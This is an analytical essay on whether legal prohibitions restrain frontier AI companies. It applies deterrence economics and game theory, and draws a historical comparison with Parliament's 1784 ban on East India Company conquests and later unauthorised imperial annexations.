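# Whether legal bans restrain AI developers that gain from expanding

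## What it takes for a ban to change what a firm does

AI developers are companies that build artificial intelligence systems and sell access to them. A few, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments regulate these companies with disclosure duties, safety tests and liability for harm, and occasionally with prohibitions, which forbid an act outright or until an authority grants a permit or licence. Examples of prohibitions include a ban on selling a certain chip to a certain country and a county's refusal to let anyone build a data centre until it has finished a zoning study.

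Most of what governments forbid AI developers to do is expand their capability, deployment or capacity. Capability is what a developer's systems can do, and it grows when the company trains a stronger model. Deployment covers the countries and trades where people use those systems and the tasks they use them for. Capacity is the chips, buildings and electricity behind both. A rule that stops one kind of growth may not stop the others. A company that cannot release a model to the public may still use it for its own research, and a company that cannot put up new buildings can try to get more out of the ones it has.

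Developers have strong reasons to expand, and a recent filing lets outsiders put figures on them for one company. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it sells shares to the American public, to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and that since late 2025 the company has committed to at least $417 billion in rent for chips and servers. A long pause would put the revenue at risk, and the company would still owe the rent.

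Some heads of AI companies now ask for legal limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Bills to pause advanced development and ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields, are in committee in both houses of Congress, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The Business Times judged that the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections made some safety law more likely. Whether such a law would change what the companies do is a separate question, one that states have faced for centuries when forbidding well-placed people from doing profitable things.

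### Obedience is weak evidence

A rule binds a firm if the firm does less of the forbidden thing than it would have done without the rule. A firm can comply with a rule that doesn't bind it. Suppose a state caps each developer at five new data centres a year, and a developer that had planned to build three builds three. The cap has not changed what the developer does. If the cap were two and the developer complied, it would build one fewer data centre than it had planned.

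In November, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks while it improved its safeguards, The Business Times reported. No statute required this. If Congress had enacted a six-week waiting period a month earlier, Anthropic would have complied, and observers would probably have credited the law for a delay the company would have chosen anyway.

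Looking only at violations can also make a rule seem less effective than it is. If a firm breaks a rule twice a year but would have done the forbidden thing twenty times without it, the rule prevents most of the violations.

No one can observe what a firm would have done without a ban, so evidence of the ban's effect has to be indirect: what the firm had planned before the ban appeared, what it did in places where the ban did not apply, what unregulated competitors did, and how much the firm spent on lawyers, lobbyists and workarounds. That spending is often the most telling evidence, because a firm rarely pays to escape a rule that doesn't burden it.

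### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the standard account of when a would-be offender obeys. He did without any theory of criminal character. In his model a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way, utility being the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome. Let the offence bring an income Y, let f be the punishment in money terms, and let p be the chance of conviction. The expected utility of offending is then

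p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

The first term covers the case in which the offender pays, the second the case in which he keeps everything. For a firm that cares only about its average profit (economists call it risk-neutral) the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. The firm compares this with what it would earn by obeying. Call the difference between Y and those lawful earnings the gain, G. The firm obeys when

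p × f > G

The left-hand side is the expected penalty: what detection would cost the firm, multiplied by the chance of detection. (Detection here stands for the whole road from breach to punishment.)

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion a year could make €2 billion in extra profit from a product that the law forbids. A fine of 3% of turnover, one of the ceilings in the European Union's AI Act, would be €600 million. Even if detection were certain, the firm could sell the product, pay the fine and finish €1.4 billion ahead. More inspectors would not change this, because the chance of detection cannot exceed 100%. If the authority caught only one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed €8 billion, or 40% of turnover, to give the firm a financial reason to obey.

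An order to withdraw the product is a different kind of sanction because it takes away the gain itself. How much of the gain it takes away depends on when the order comes.

| Sanction | What a caught firm loses | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | €0.6 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Fine, and withdrawal after half the profit is in | €1.6 billion | No chance is high enough |
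| Fine, and withdrawal before the first sale | €2.6 billion | Above 77% |
| Fine, and withdrawal of a whole product line worth €10 billion | €10.6 billion | Above 19% |

If detection is certain, the order in this example has to arrive before the product has earned 30% of its profit. That deadline is hard to meet for AI. If most of a developer's revenue comes from models under six months old, as Anthropic's does, a regulator that needs a year to reach a decision will order the withdrawal of a model the company has already replaced. A regulator can get around this by putting more than the banned product at risk, as the last row of the table shows. That row also shows why companies would fight hard against such a power.

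### Certainty and severity

For a risk-neutral firm, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection, because either change doubles the expected penalty. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it. Becker concluded that, if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. He also noted that this policy could run into trouble if judges or juries refuse to convict.

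Past some point, making a penalty heavier probably lowers the chance that anyone will impose it, and this matters for AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar and now before Congress, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Those penalties are large enough on paper, but a government that uses a company's models in its own offices and sees the company as an asset against China may not want to dissolve it, and the company can work this out.

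Research on ordinary crime also counts against saving on enforcement and relying on harsh penalties. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence, relying on five studies, and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony could bring a sentence of 25 years or more, was associated with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who already had two strikes, though the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. The other three studies, which examined longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and the harsher punishment young people face when they move from juvenile to adult courts, found no convincing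 evidence of deterrence. Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence deters very little additional crime, possibly none.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) apply the finding to AI and suggest that money spent on monitoring may achieve more than higher statutory penalties. This seems right only once the penalty exceeds what the firm gains by breaking the ban. Nagin's evidence concerns individuals, and he attributes part of the effect to the shame, family censure and job loss that an arrest itself brings. Companies face something comparable in nervous customers and a falling share price, but his studies did not measure it. More important, the research that found severity useless examined punishments that were already severe. A €600 million fine against a €2 billion gain is mild by comparison, so increasing it should still make a large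 difference. Nagin himself adds that the consequence must be "sufficiently costly", and Curl and Rozenshtein concede that a firm may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

Certainty is also hard to achieve because a sanction depends on several steps. Nagin describes p as the product of several probabilities, one for each stage of the legal process. For a firm, the stages might be that somebody notices the breach, an agency opens a case, the agency proves it, and the courts uphold the decision. If each stage has an 80% chance, the chance of a sanction is 41%. The expected value of the €2.6 billion sanction in the table is then about €1.1 billion, roughly half of what the firm stands to gain.

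### The rival

So far the example has included only one firm and the regulator. Now two competing firms, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or expand. The numbers represent profit.

| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A expands** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Without a rule, A does better by expanding whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B expands. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both expand and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

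A ban lowers a firm's payoff from expanding by the expected penalty. Without a ban, a firm earns 2 more by expanding than by holding back if its rival holds back, and 1 more if its rival expands, so an expected penalty above 2 makes holding back the best choice in both cases. Both firms then hold back and earn 3 each. Although the ban takes an option away from them, each earns more than if both had expanded, which is one reason a sincere executive might ask for a ban even though he would never hold back alone.

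With a weaker penalty of 1.5, a firm still does better by expanding if its rival holds back (3.5 against 3), but worse if its rival expands (−0.5 against 0). One firm will therefore probably break the rule while the other obeys it, and which firm breaks it depends largely on who moves first. If the penalty is below 1, both firms expand and pay it, so the ban works as a tax.

Suppose the penalty is 3 but applies only to A. B still expands and earns 5. A complies and earns 0, because expanding would leave it with 1 − 3 = −2. By the definition given earlier, the rule binds A, but it does not restrain B, and it leaves A worse off than it would be with no rule. Repealing the rule would raise A's payoff from 0 to 1, while extending it to B would raise A's payoff to 3. A firm in A's position would probably lobby for extension where the same government can regulate its rival, and for repeal where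 the rival is abroad.

In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the document to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless its AI systems come to improve their successors. Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable risk, so the warning should be discounted somewhat. But Amodei has made much the same point himself. The Business Times quotes him calling six weeks a "very substantial" delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

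Customers spend mostly on models under six months old, which suggests how much revenue Anthropic might lose if it stopped alone. This is much weaker evidence of what it would lose if every developer paused, since customers would then have no newer model to move to, and many would presumably keep paying for the old one.

The table treats A and B as identical, but real competitors differ. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. He may be right about some of them. A large firm will lobby for the same bill whether it wants relief from a race or wants to burden small competitors. To tell which motive it has, one has to look at which firms the rule would burden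 most, and in particular at whether it would stop the large firm from doing something it had planned.

The numbers also leave out the danger that the executives describe. Suppose that expansion by either firm exposes both to a harm of 3. Expanding alone now yields 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so a firm that is confident its rival will hold back will do the same, even with no penalty. A firm that expects its rival to expand will still expand, because −2 is better than −3. In that situation the two firms lack verification, a way for an outsider to check that each is keeping the rule. Enforcement, which is what follows a breach, becomes secondary. It is hard to know from outside how much the executives' stated fears affect their companies' decisions, and this makes a large difference to what sort of law would be enough.

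### How a prohibition can leak

Both models represent the government and the firm each as a single decision-maker, but in practice orders pass down a chain. Economists call whoever gives an order the principal and whoever acts on it the agent, who has separate interests and information. A legislature is principal to a regulator, the regulator to a company, and the company's head office to its subsidiaries and research teams. The agent nearly always knows more than the principal. For example, a ministry knows mostly what a developer chooses to report about its current training runs. Distance makes this worse, because an agent who is months away from the principal can act first and explain later.

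Some violations are easier to detect than others. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a chip shipment crossing a border is relatively easy to check, while enforcing rules on a company's internal safety practices depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. They add that a rule needs an agency with the legal authority, expertise and budget to pursue violators. Enforcement is easier when there are few firms to watch, which helps somewhat in the case of frontier AI.

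No authority can watch every firm, so much of the value of punishing one lies in its effect on others in the same position. Criminologists call this general deterrence, and use "specific deterrence" for the effect on the punished offender. General deterrence depends on what other firms believe about their own chances of being punished, so Curl and Rozenshtein think well-publicised cases may matter more than their direct effect on the defendants would suggest. But a well-known fine that was plainly smaller than the offender's gain encourages other firms to commit the same offence.

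Displacement is the movement of a forbidden activity to a place, firm or form that the rule does not reach. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can enter a market easily, rules that bind only established firms may shift the activity to less scrupulous providers. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes the problem at the level of states, which compete with one another through their AI rules while companies behave strategically among them. A developer can also change the form of the activity. Several laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer that stops just short of the threshold complies with the law, perhaps with a system nearly as capable as the one it gave up. Judging such a rule therefore requires counting what happened outside its reach as well as inside.

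Finally, the government itself can weaken a ban by approving a breach after the fact, whether by letting the firm keep the gains, licensing the activity or changing the rule. Officials may do this without being corrupt, because undoing the breach may harm customers, workers or the treasury. But firms can anticipate approval. In the example of the €2.6 billion sanction, if detection is certain but the firm sees a one-in-two chance of approval, the expected penalty drops to €1.3 billion and the firm sells the €2 billion product. A firm that thinks its breach may be approved also has a reason to expand fast, because undoing a larger breach would do more harm.

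### Five questions

The quantities in these models are seldom recorded. Nobody wrote down a colonial governor's chance of being caught in the 1790s, and no AI company publishes its estimate of what it would earn by breaching a ban. But there is usually enough evidence to answer five simpler questions, which apply to each of eight cases: two from the history of empire, one from pollution control, four from current AI governance by governments and companies, and one on bans that legislatures have not enacted.

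1. **What did the rule forbid?** The wording decides which kind of expansion it covered and how easily the activity could move elsewhere. It also matters whether anyone had wanted to do the forbidden thing.
2. **Who gained from breaking it?** This is G. It may go to the company, to an employee or officer acting on his own account, or to the government that made the rule.
3. **Who could see a breach?** The answer gives a rough idea of p, and of how long the authority took to learn what had happened.
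4. **What did a breach cost?** The penalty that counts is the one offenders really paid, after delays, appeals and pardons, which may be far from the maximum in the statute.
5. **Did the rule bind rivals too?** If it did not, the rivals may have taken up what the obedient firm gave up, and the obedient firm had a reason to work for the rule's repeal.

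## Parliament's ban on conquest in India, 1784 to 1813

In 1784 the British Parliament forbade the East India Company's government in Calcutta to start a war in India without orders from London, and declared conquest there contrary to the nation's wishes. By 1813, when Parliament renewed the Company's charter, the Company held most of southern India, a large part of the upper Ganges plain, and Delhi, nearly all of which it had acquired since the ban.

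The Company was a London trading corporation, founded in 1600 with a monopoly of British trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its shareholders, called proprietors, elected a Court of Directors, which sent orders to governors at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay. From 1765 the Company also collected the taxes of Bengal, which helped to pay for an army. In an August 2026 essay republished by DT Next, the historian William Dalrymple puts this army at about 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of Britain's own, and compares the Company with today's technology companies. He concedes that the comparison fails on armies and conquered land. It also fails on who profited, because the Company's shareholders could lose money on a conquest that made a governor's reputation, while an AI developer's owners expect to gain from its expansion.

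### Why Parliament wanted the wars to stop

Ministers had a financial stake in the Company well before 1784. From 1767 it paid the state £400,000 a year and in return kept its Indian territory. According to *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (Chandra, 1932), the arrangement rested on a belief that the Company had an enormous surplus, when its finances were poor. The Company had been fighting Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore in the south, and in 1769 it made peace on his terms. A famine devastated Bengal in 1770. The directors went on declaring dividends of 12% or more until 1772, when they admitted that the Company was over a million pounds short. The next year it asked Parliament for a loan of £1.5 million.

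Parliament imposed conditions on the East India Company in the Regulating Act of 1773, which put a governor-general in Calcutta and required him to obey the Company's directors. The Act also let ministers see the letters that came from India, but Parliament did not give them access to the directors' draft replies until 1781. Meanwhile the Company fought the Marathas, a confederacy of states in western and central India, and then Mysore again. Two parliamentary committees investigated, and in 1782 the Commons resolved against further conquest.

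The House also resolved that Warren Hastings, the governor-general, should come home. The directors agreed, but the proprietors refused to recall him and he stayed. Chandra notes that by 1783 a large share of the proprietors had returned from India. A Commons resolution could not control the Company, and in 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand its government to seven commissioners named by Parliament, but his bill failed. William Pitt's milder India Act, passed the next year, left the Company in charge but under the supervision of ministers.

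### What the clause forbade

The 1784 Act adopted the language of a Commons resolution declaring that schemes of conquest and extension of dominion in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour" and the policy of the nation. Parliament's *East India Company Act 1793*, which extended the Company's trade monopoly for another twenty years, repeated it. This language was only a preamble, but the enforceable part prohibited the governor-general and his council from declaring war, beginning hostilities, or signing a treaty that committed the Company to fight for an Indian ruler, unless they had the express command of the Court of Directors or its Secret Committee, a small group of directors that handled confidential orders.

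The ban had one large exception, which let the governor-general act at once if an enemy had begun hostilities, or was actually preparing to, against the British in India or a state they had promised to defend. He then had to report what he had done and why by the quickest means he could find.

The clause restricted how wars could begin but did not restrict the acquisition of land. A governor could take provinces at the end of a permitted war, or take them without fighting from an ally who had fallen behind on his payments. *Remarks on the Extension of Territory Which Has Taken Place in India*, an 1812 tract reprinted in 1818, makes this its main legal point in defending the greatest of the annexing governors. The tract is right about the clause's wording, although a member of Parliament who voted for the preamble would probably not have expected this reading.

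Two bodies in London supervised the governors. The directors wrote the orders, and a new Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, read all the Company's papers. History Home's *1784 India Act* explains that the directors in practice had to obey the Board's orders, and that the Board could send orders straight to India in an emergency. Consent from the "directors" could therefore mean consent from ministers, even if most directors objected.

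Governors had more reason to fear recall, which either the directors or the Crown could order, than prosecution. The 1793 Act made wilful disobedience of the directors a misdemeanour that courts in India or Britain could try. An accused governor could plead necessity, but he had to prove it. The Company could not release a convicted governor from his sentence or restore him to a post from which the court had dismissed him. But somebody had to prosecute, and the trial of Hastings gave little encouragement to do so. It opened in 1788 on charges of misgovernment and corruption, with Edmund Burke leading the impeachment, and ended in acquittal seven years later. The special court that the 1784 Act created for offences in India seems never to have tried anyone.

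### Cornwallis, Shore and Wellesley

Lord Cornwallis governed from 1786 to 1793, and his one big war fitted the exception well. At the end of 1789 Tipu Sultan, Hyder Ali's son and successor, attacked Travancore, a small state in the far south-west under the Company's protection. Cornwallis fought him from 1790 to 1792 in alliance with the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad, the ruler of a large state in the Deccan. Tipu gave up about half his territory, which the three allies divided. The Commons supported the war, and the king made Cornwallis a marquess. When Parliament renewed the ban by statute in 1793, it let the Company keep the territory it had "lately obtained", which must have included Cornwallis's conquests.

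Sir John Shore, who followed him, kept out of wars between Indian states. He did not intervene when the Marathas defeated the Nizam in 1795, although the Nizam had been the Company's ally against Tipu. He did take some smaller steps, extending the Company's authority over Benares in 1795 and, shortly before he left in 1798, replacing the ruler of Oudh, a dependent state on the Ganges, with one who agreed to pay the Company more.

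Under Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, the pace changed completely.

| Year | Governor | What the Company gained | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | Cornwallis | Guntur district | Claim under a 1768 treaty with the Nizam |
| 1792 | Cornwallis | A share of half of Mysore | War |
| 1795 | Shore | Authority over Benares | Agreement with the raja |
| 1799 | Wellesley | Large parts of Mysore, and control of the rest | War |
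| 1800 | Wellesley | Tanjore | Settlement of a disputed succession |
| 1800 | Wellesley | Districts of Hyderabad | Land in place of the Nizam's payments for troops |
| 1801 | Wellesley | The Carnatic, on the south-east coast | Forfeiture for alleged treachery |
| 1801 | Wellesley | About half of Oudh | Land in place of the ruler's payments for troops |
| 1803 | Wellesley | Delhi, Agra, the land between the upper Ganges and Jumna, and Orissa | War with two Maratha rulers |

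According to the nineteenth-century historian J. C. Marshman, 18 million of the 22 million people whom a later census counted in the province of Madras lived on land that Wellesley had annexed (*Lord Wellesley's Administration continued, 1799–1802*).

The Company's debt grew too, from about £17 million in 1797 to about £31 million in 1806. The wars and the larger army cost more than the new provinces raised in taxes.

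### How Wellesley got round the ban

Wellesley relied on the exception for his first war. In 1798 he learned that Tipu had sent envoys to the French island of Mauritius to ask for soldiers. Fewer than a hundred volunteers came back with them, but Bonaparte had landed an army in Egypt that summer, and an alliance between Mysore and France was a reasonable worry. Wellesley treated the embassy as preparation for war, and his army stormed Tipu's capital, Seringapatam, in May 1799. The Act did not define how much preparation was enough, so the governor-general decided, and the people entitled to disagree with him learned the facts from his letters.

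These letters took around five months to reach London, and a reply took as long again. Marshman records that Wellesley at one point went seven months without reliable news from home. The main Maratha campaign of 1803 began in August and ended in December, so it was over before the directors in London could read that it had begun. In terms of the deterrence condition, London was almost certain to find out about a breach, since armies can't conquer a province secretly, but it found out too late to stop one.

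In 1759, in one of the first appeals for British rule in India, Robert Clive, the Company's commander in Bengal, sent a relative named Walsh to persuade the elder Pitt that the Crown should take over the territory. According to Chandra, Walsh warned that if the state held back, the Company would acquire the territory in time, and would be "under a necessity" to do so for its own quiet and safety, quite apart from any profit. He had more or less foreseen how the exception to the ban would work, because each new province had a neighbour, and a governor who looked for hostile preparations across the border could usually find some.

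Wellesley's defenders did not think this was evasion. *Remarks on the Extension of Territory* argues that Parliament could not sensibly have banned war outright while strong military states surrounded the Company, nor expected the Company to hand a beaten enemy's resources back. The tract concludes that the Act must have been aimed only at wars of "irregular ambition". That reasoning is hard to fault, but the tract then reviews every acquisition since 1784 and reaches the suspiciously favorable finding that all of them came from a just and necessary war or a legitimate right. If a war counts as just whenever the governor and his friends consider it necessary, the ban would have allowed anything he was likely to do.

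The same tract makes a better point about Parliament's own conduct. In July 1800, after the Company had conquered Mysore and taken Tanjore, Parliament passed an act whose opening words said that the Company's territories in the Indian peninsula had become "so much extended" that they needed new rules. The act also provided courts for any province that the Company might annex to Bengal "hereafter". The tract treats this as proof that the ban had never covered annexation, but a conquered province needs courts whether or not the conquest was legal. Still, a governor reading the act in Calcutta could reasonably conclude that Parliament would let the Company keep what he took. The act amounted to approval after the fact, and it was in print before Wellesley took the Carnatic, half of Oudh or Delhi.

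### Land without war

Much of the land changed hands without a declaration of war. Wellesley usually used the subsidiary alliance, under which an Indian ruler paid for Company troops to protect his state and gave up an independent foreign policy. When a ruler fell behind on the heavy payments, or seemed likely to, the Company asked for territory instead, and he could hardly refuse because its troops were already in his country. The ban did apply to new treaties of this type if they guaranteed a ruler's possessions. *Remarks on the Extension of Territory* answers that Wellesley kept the government at home informed, and counts "long acquiescence" as a form of sanction. But the Act required an express command beforehand.

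The directors' own instructions about the Carnatic were largely at odds with the ban. Its ruler, the nabob, owed the Company money and was mortgaging his districts to European lenders at Madras. In 1795 the directors asked Lord Hobart, the governor there, to persuade him to give up some of those districts. The nabob refused on the advice of his lenders, who would have lost their profits. In Marshman's account, Hobart then proposed force, Shore forbade it, and the directors recalled Hobart after the quarrel. They then asked Wellesley to call at Madras on his way out and try again. When war with Tipu seemed likely, they told the Indian government to take possession of the Carnatic and not to give it up without their instructions.

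Wellesley at first asked only for money. After the fall of Seringapatam, British officers found papers there that Wellesley took as evidence of secret correspondence between Tipu and two successive nabobs. Marshman found the evidence conclusive, but later historians have doubted it. Wellesley then waited, partly because other negotiations were unfinished, and the delay gave the directors and the Board time to approve. When the nabob died in 1801, the Company offered the throne to his heir on condition that he surrender the government. The heir refused, so the Company offered the same terms to a cousin, who accepted.

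Marshman says that Wellesley made his southern annexations in "direct contravention" of the resolutions of every public authority in England, and that those authorities then heartily approved of them. The approval is clear enough, but the contravention is harder to reconcile with the rest of his account, in which the directors spent years pressing for the Carnatic. They seem to have disliked conquest in general but wanted the Carnatic. A governor who receives both messages will naturally act on the one he prefers.

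Wellesley himself stood to gain mostly honour. The king made him a marquess after the war in Mysore, though he was disgusted that it was only an Irish title, and the Company gave him a pension of £5,000 a year. Military officers could expect prize money, and the government in Calcutta got new revenue to borrow against. If a war went badly, the Company bore most of the cost.

### The French, and an admiral who said no

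The India Acts did not bind France or the Indian states. Wellesley stressed this, and the danger from France was real. Marshman reports that French raiders based on Mauritius and Bourbon had cost the merchants of Calcutta alone some 20 million rupees. When Britain and France made peace in 1802, the directors ordered cuts in the Indian army. Wellesley delayed them, and soon afterwards Bonaparte sent warships and 1,400 soldiers to Pondicherry, a French settlement on the south-east coast. Had Wellesley obeyed, he would have had fewer troops to meet them. But it is much less obvious that the French threat justified annexing half of Oudh, hundreds of miles from the sea.

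A rule requiring orders from home did stop Wellesley once. In 1800 he assembled ships and troops to capture Mauritius and Bourbon. Admiral Rainier, who commanded the naval squadron, left his letter unanswered for six weeks and then refused to sail without the king's express command, sent through the Admiralty. The expedition collapsed, and the islands remained French for years. Marshman attributes the refusal to professional jealousy, and he may be right, but the rule gave Rainier a respectable reason, and the ministry officially credited him with a sense of public duty. Rainier could refuse because he did not answer to Wellesley. Nobody in Calcutta had a similar power to stop Wellesley from attacking the Marathas. Parliament later removed the naval obstacle by putting the navy, like the army, at the governor-general's disposal.

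### Recall and a partial retreat

The directors turned against Wellesley over the cost of his wars, his favours for private merchants who competed with the Company, and the college he founded in Calcutta without asking them. In a letter to the Board, they set out their complaints and their own reading of the 1784 Act. Ministers were slower to lose patience. Henry Dundas, who ran the Board until 1801, had largely supported Wellesley. Lord Castlereagh, in charge from 1802, had doubts about the treaty of Bassein, signed at the end of that year. Under the treaty, the Peshwa, the nominal head of the Marathas, accepted British protection. The treaty led to the war of 1803.

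In 1804 Wellesley went to war with Holkar, another Maratha ruler, who chased a British force back to Agra. Early in 1805 the Company's army failed repeatedly to storm the fortress of Bharatpur. Ministers and directors now agreed to send Cornwallis, aged 66, to replace Wellesley. Wellesley had received a title and a pension after the conquest of Mysore, but he was recalled when a war was going badly and money was running out. That pattern deters governors from losing wars, and perhaps from fighting expensive ones, but it is much less clear that it deters them from starting wars in breach of the ban.

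Cornwallis reached Calcutta in July 1805, found the soldiers' pay months in arrears and meant to give up much of what Wellesley had won. He died in October. Sir George Barlow took over, made peace with the Maratha rulers, returned the fortress of Gwalior and some other territory, and withdrew the Company's protection from several Rajput states in the west. He did not return the Carnatic, Tanjore, the Oudh districts, Orissa or Delhi, and he resisted suggestions from home to loosen the treaty of Bassein. The Company therefore gave up some of its most recent and expensive commitments but kept most of the land it had annexed.

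James Paull, a merchant who had traded in Oudh, brought charges in the Commons against Wellesley over his treatment of that state. Lord Folkestone took up the case after Paull lost his seat. In March 1808 the House rejected Folkestone's motion by a large majority and passed another approving Wellesley's conduct. A separate attempt over the Carnatic failed the same year. No court tried Wellesley for disobedience, so he never had to prove to a judge that it had been necessary. In 1837 a later set of directors voted him £20,000 because he was short of money.

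### What held Shore and Barlow back

Two governors behaved more or less as the Act intended. One of them, Shore, had the same law as Wellesley, the same slow post and an ambiguous set of instructions. He was also cautious, he respected the Maratha army, and his own officers came close to mutiny over pay and promotion. Any of these three might have kept him at peace in 1795. The Act may still have mattered, because it gave Shore, who did not want a war, a good answer to people like Hobart who did. A law can bind cautious officials such as Shore without binding bold ones such as Wellesley, whom ministers chose, so its average effect depends on which kind the government appoints.

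Barlow is more useful evidence because his policy changed. As a senior official under Wellesley he had supported expansion, and in 1803 he argued that Britain should leave no Indian state outside its control. Two years later he was handing back territory. The debt and his orders from home had changed in the meantime, but the statute and his character had not. This suggests that ministers could restrain a governor if they wanted to strongly enough, by choosing the man and telling him clearly to stop, and that for most of Wellesley's term they did not.

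The clause may still have had some effect. Wellesley was careful to present Tipu as the aggressor, to collect evidence against the nabobs and to obtain land by treaty, and without the ban he might have moved sooner or more crudely. He might also have taken more, though it is hard to say what. The ban seems to have affected the legal form of his conquests and perhaps their timing, but there is little sign that it reduced their extent. Three or four governors are too few to separate the effect of a law from that of temperament or money. A statistical study of unauthorised expansion after 1818 has far more cases.

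Lord Minto, who governed from 1807 to 1813, added little territory in India. He made his main conquests overseas, taking Mauritius from the French in 1810 and Java from the Dutch, who were then under French rule, in 1811. In July 1813 Parliament renewed the Company's charter and let it keep the British territories in India, including those Wellesley had added.

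## Conquests that governments had not authorised, 1818 to 1932

The East India Company finished its conquest of the Marathas in 1818, five years after Parliament renewed its charter. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson classes this conquest as unauthorised in *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024). He tried to list every territory that a great power took by force or coercion between 1816 and 2014, and to identify who ordered each acquisition. People with no authority to expand the state made 55 (22%) of the 251 acquisitions he could classify.

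Britain accounts for 20 of the 55 cases, France for 19, Russia for seven, Germany and Japan for four each, and the United States for one, Andrew Jackson's invasion of Florida. The territories range from small Pacific islands to Manchuria, which had 30 million inhabitants. Comparing these cases can help show whether governments lost control mainly because they were far away, and what made them accept the result. Wellesley's career alone could not answer these questions.

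### Acting first

In Anderson's account of unauthorised conquest, someone on the frontier first takes territory without orders, and leaders in the capital then decide whether to keep it. The person on the frontier might be an army officer, a colonial official, an explorer, a trader or the head of a chartered company (a private business with government privileges to trade and sometimes to rule).

Like Wellesley, these agents knew more than their superiors and often wanted something different. In 1850 the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin for Russia, when a letter from St Petersburg took at least five months to bring a reply. The agents' aims differed partly because ministers had to think about the budget, parliament or court, and the other great powers, while an officer on the frontier was thinking about a hostile neighbour and perhaps a promotion.

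Empires had too many remote and unpopular posts to fill them only with obedient people, and before the telegraph nobody in the capital could watch a frontier. Ministers could have punished disobedience afterwards, but they seldom did.

### Why governments kept what they had not ordered

Anderson divides the cost of a territory into the cost of acquiring it and the cost of governing it. By the time ministers hear of an unauthorised conquest, most of the acquisition cost can't be recovered. Suppose a province is worth 100 to a government, and costs 60 to conquer and 70 to govern and defend. Ministers who are asked beforehand refuse, because they would lose 30. If an officer conquers the province anyway, the 60 is gone whatever they do, and keeping the province leaves them 30 better off than returning it. They can therefore forbid a conquest and later accept it without changing their estimate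 of its value or costs. Anderson thinks many leaders also felt that withdrawal would waste the lives and money already spent, which is a worse argument but probably influenced them more.

Withdrawing could also damage a government's support and reputation. Newspapers, opposition politicians and the officer's friends at court tended to side with their countrymen abroad, whoever had started the fighting. Agents encouraged this. When Cecil Rhodes sent expeditions in 1890 into what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that the government in London would feel obliged to rescue them if they got into trouble. Leaders also worried about prestige, less for glory than because they feared a retreat would look weak to rivals and to the peoples they already ruled. If the government in the example would lose votes and reputation worth 20 by withdrawing, it will keep any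 province worth more than 50, although it would not have ordered the conquest of one worth less than 130.

Anderson argues that leaders most often refused these conquests because of danger from outside, either war with another great power or a strong regional state, or economic isolation. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 600 in a war would be enough to make ministers return the province worth 100. Leaders sometimes run such risks for conquests they have planned, but they are less willing to when somebody else has chosen the time, place and size of the conquest and they have not prepared for it. Other reasons occasionally mattered. In 1835 the British colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, gave up the Transkei in southern Africa because he thought it worthless and because the treatment of its people had disgusted the public.

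A government that had accepted a province found it awkward to punish the man who took it. The public often admired him, and a trial would have revealed that ministers had lost control, so ministers preferred to cover the matter up. Many agents received medals and promotions. The penalty f in the deterrence condition was therefore close to zero or even negative, so a higher chance of detection could not have deterred anyone. The agents could see this, and Anderson describes the result as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the consequences.

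### What the telegraph changed

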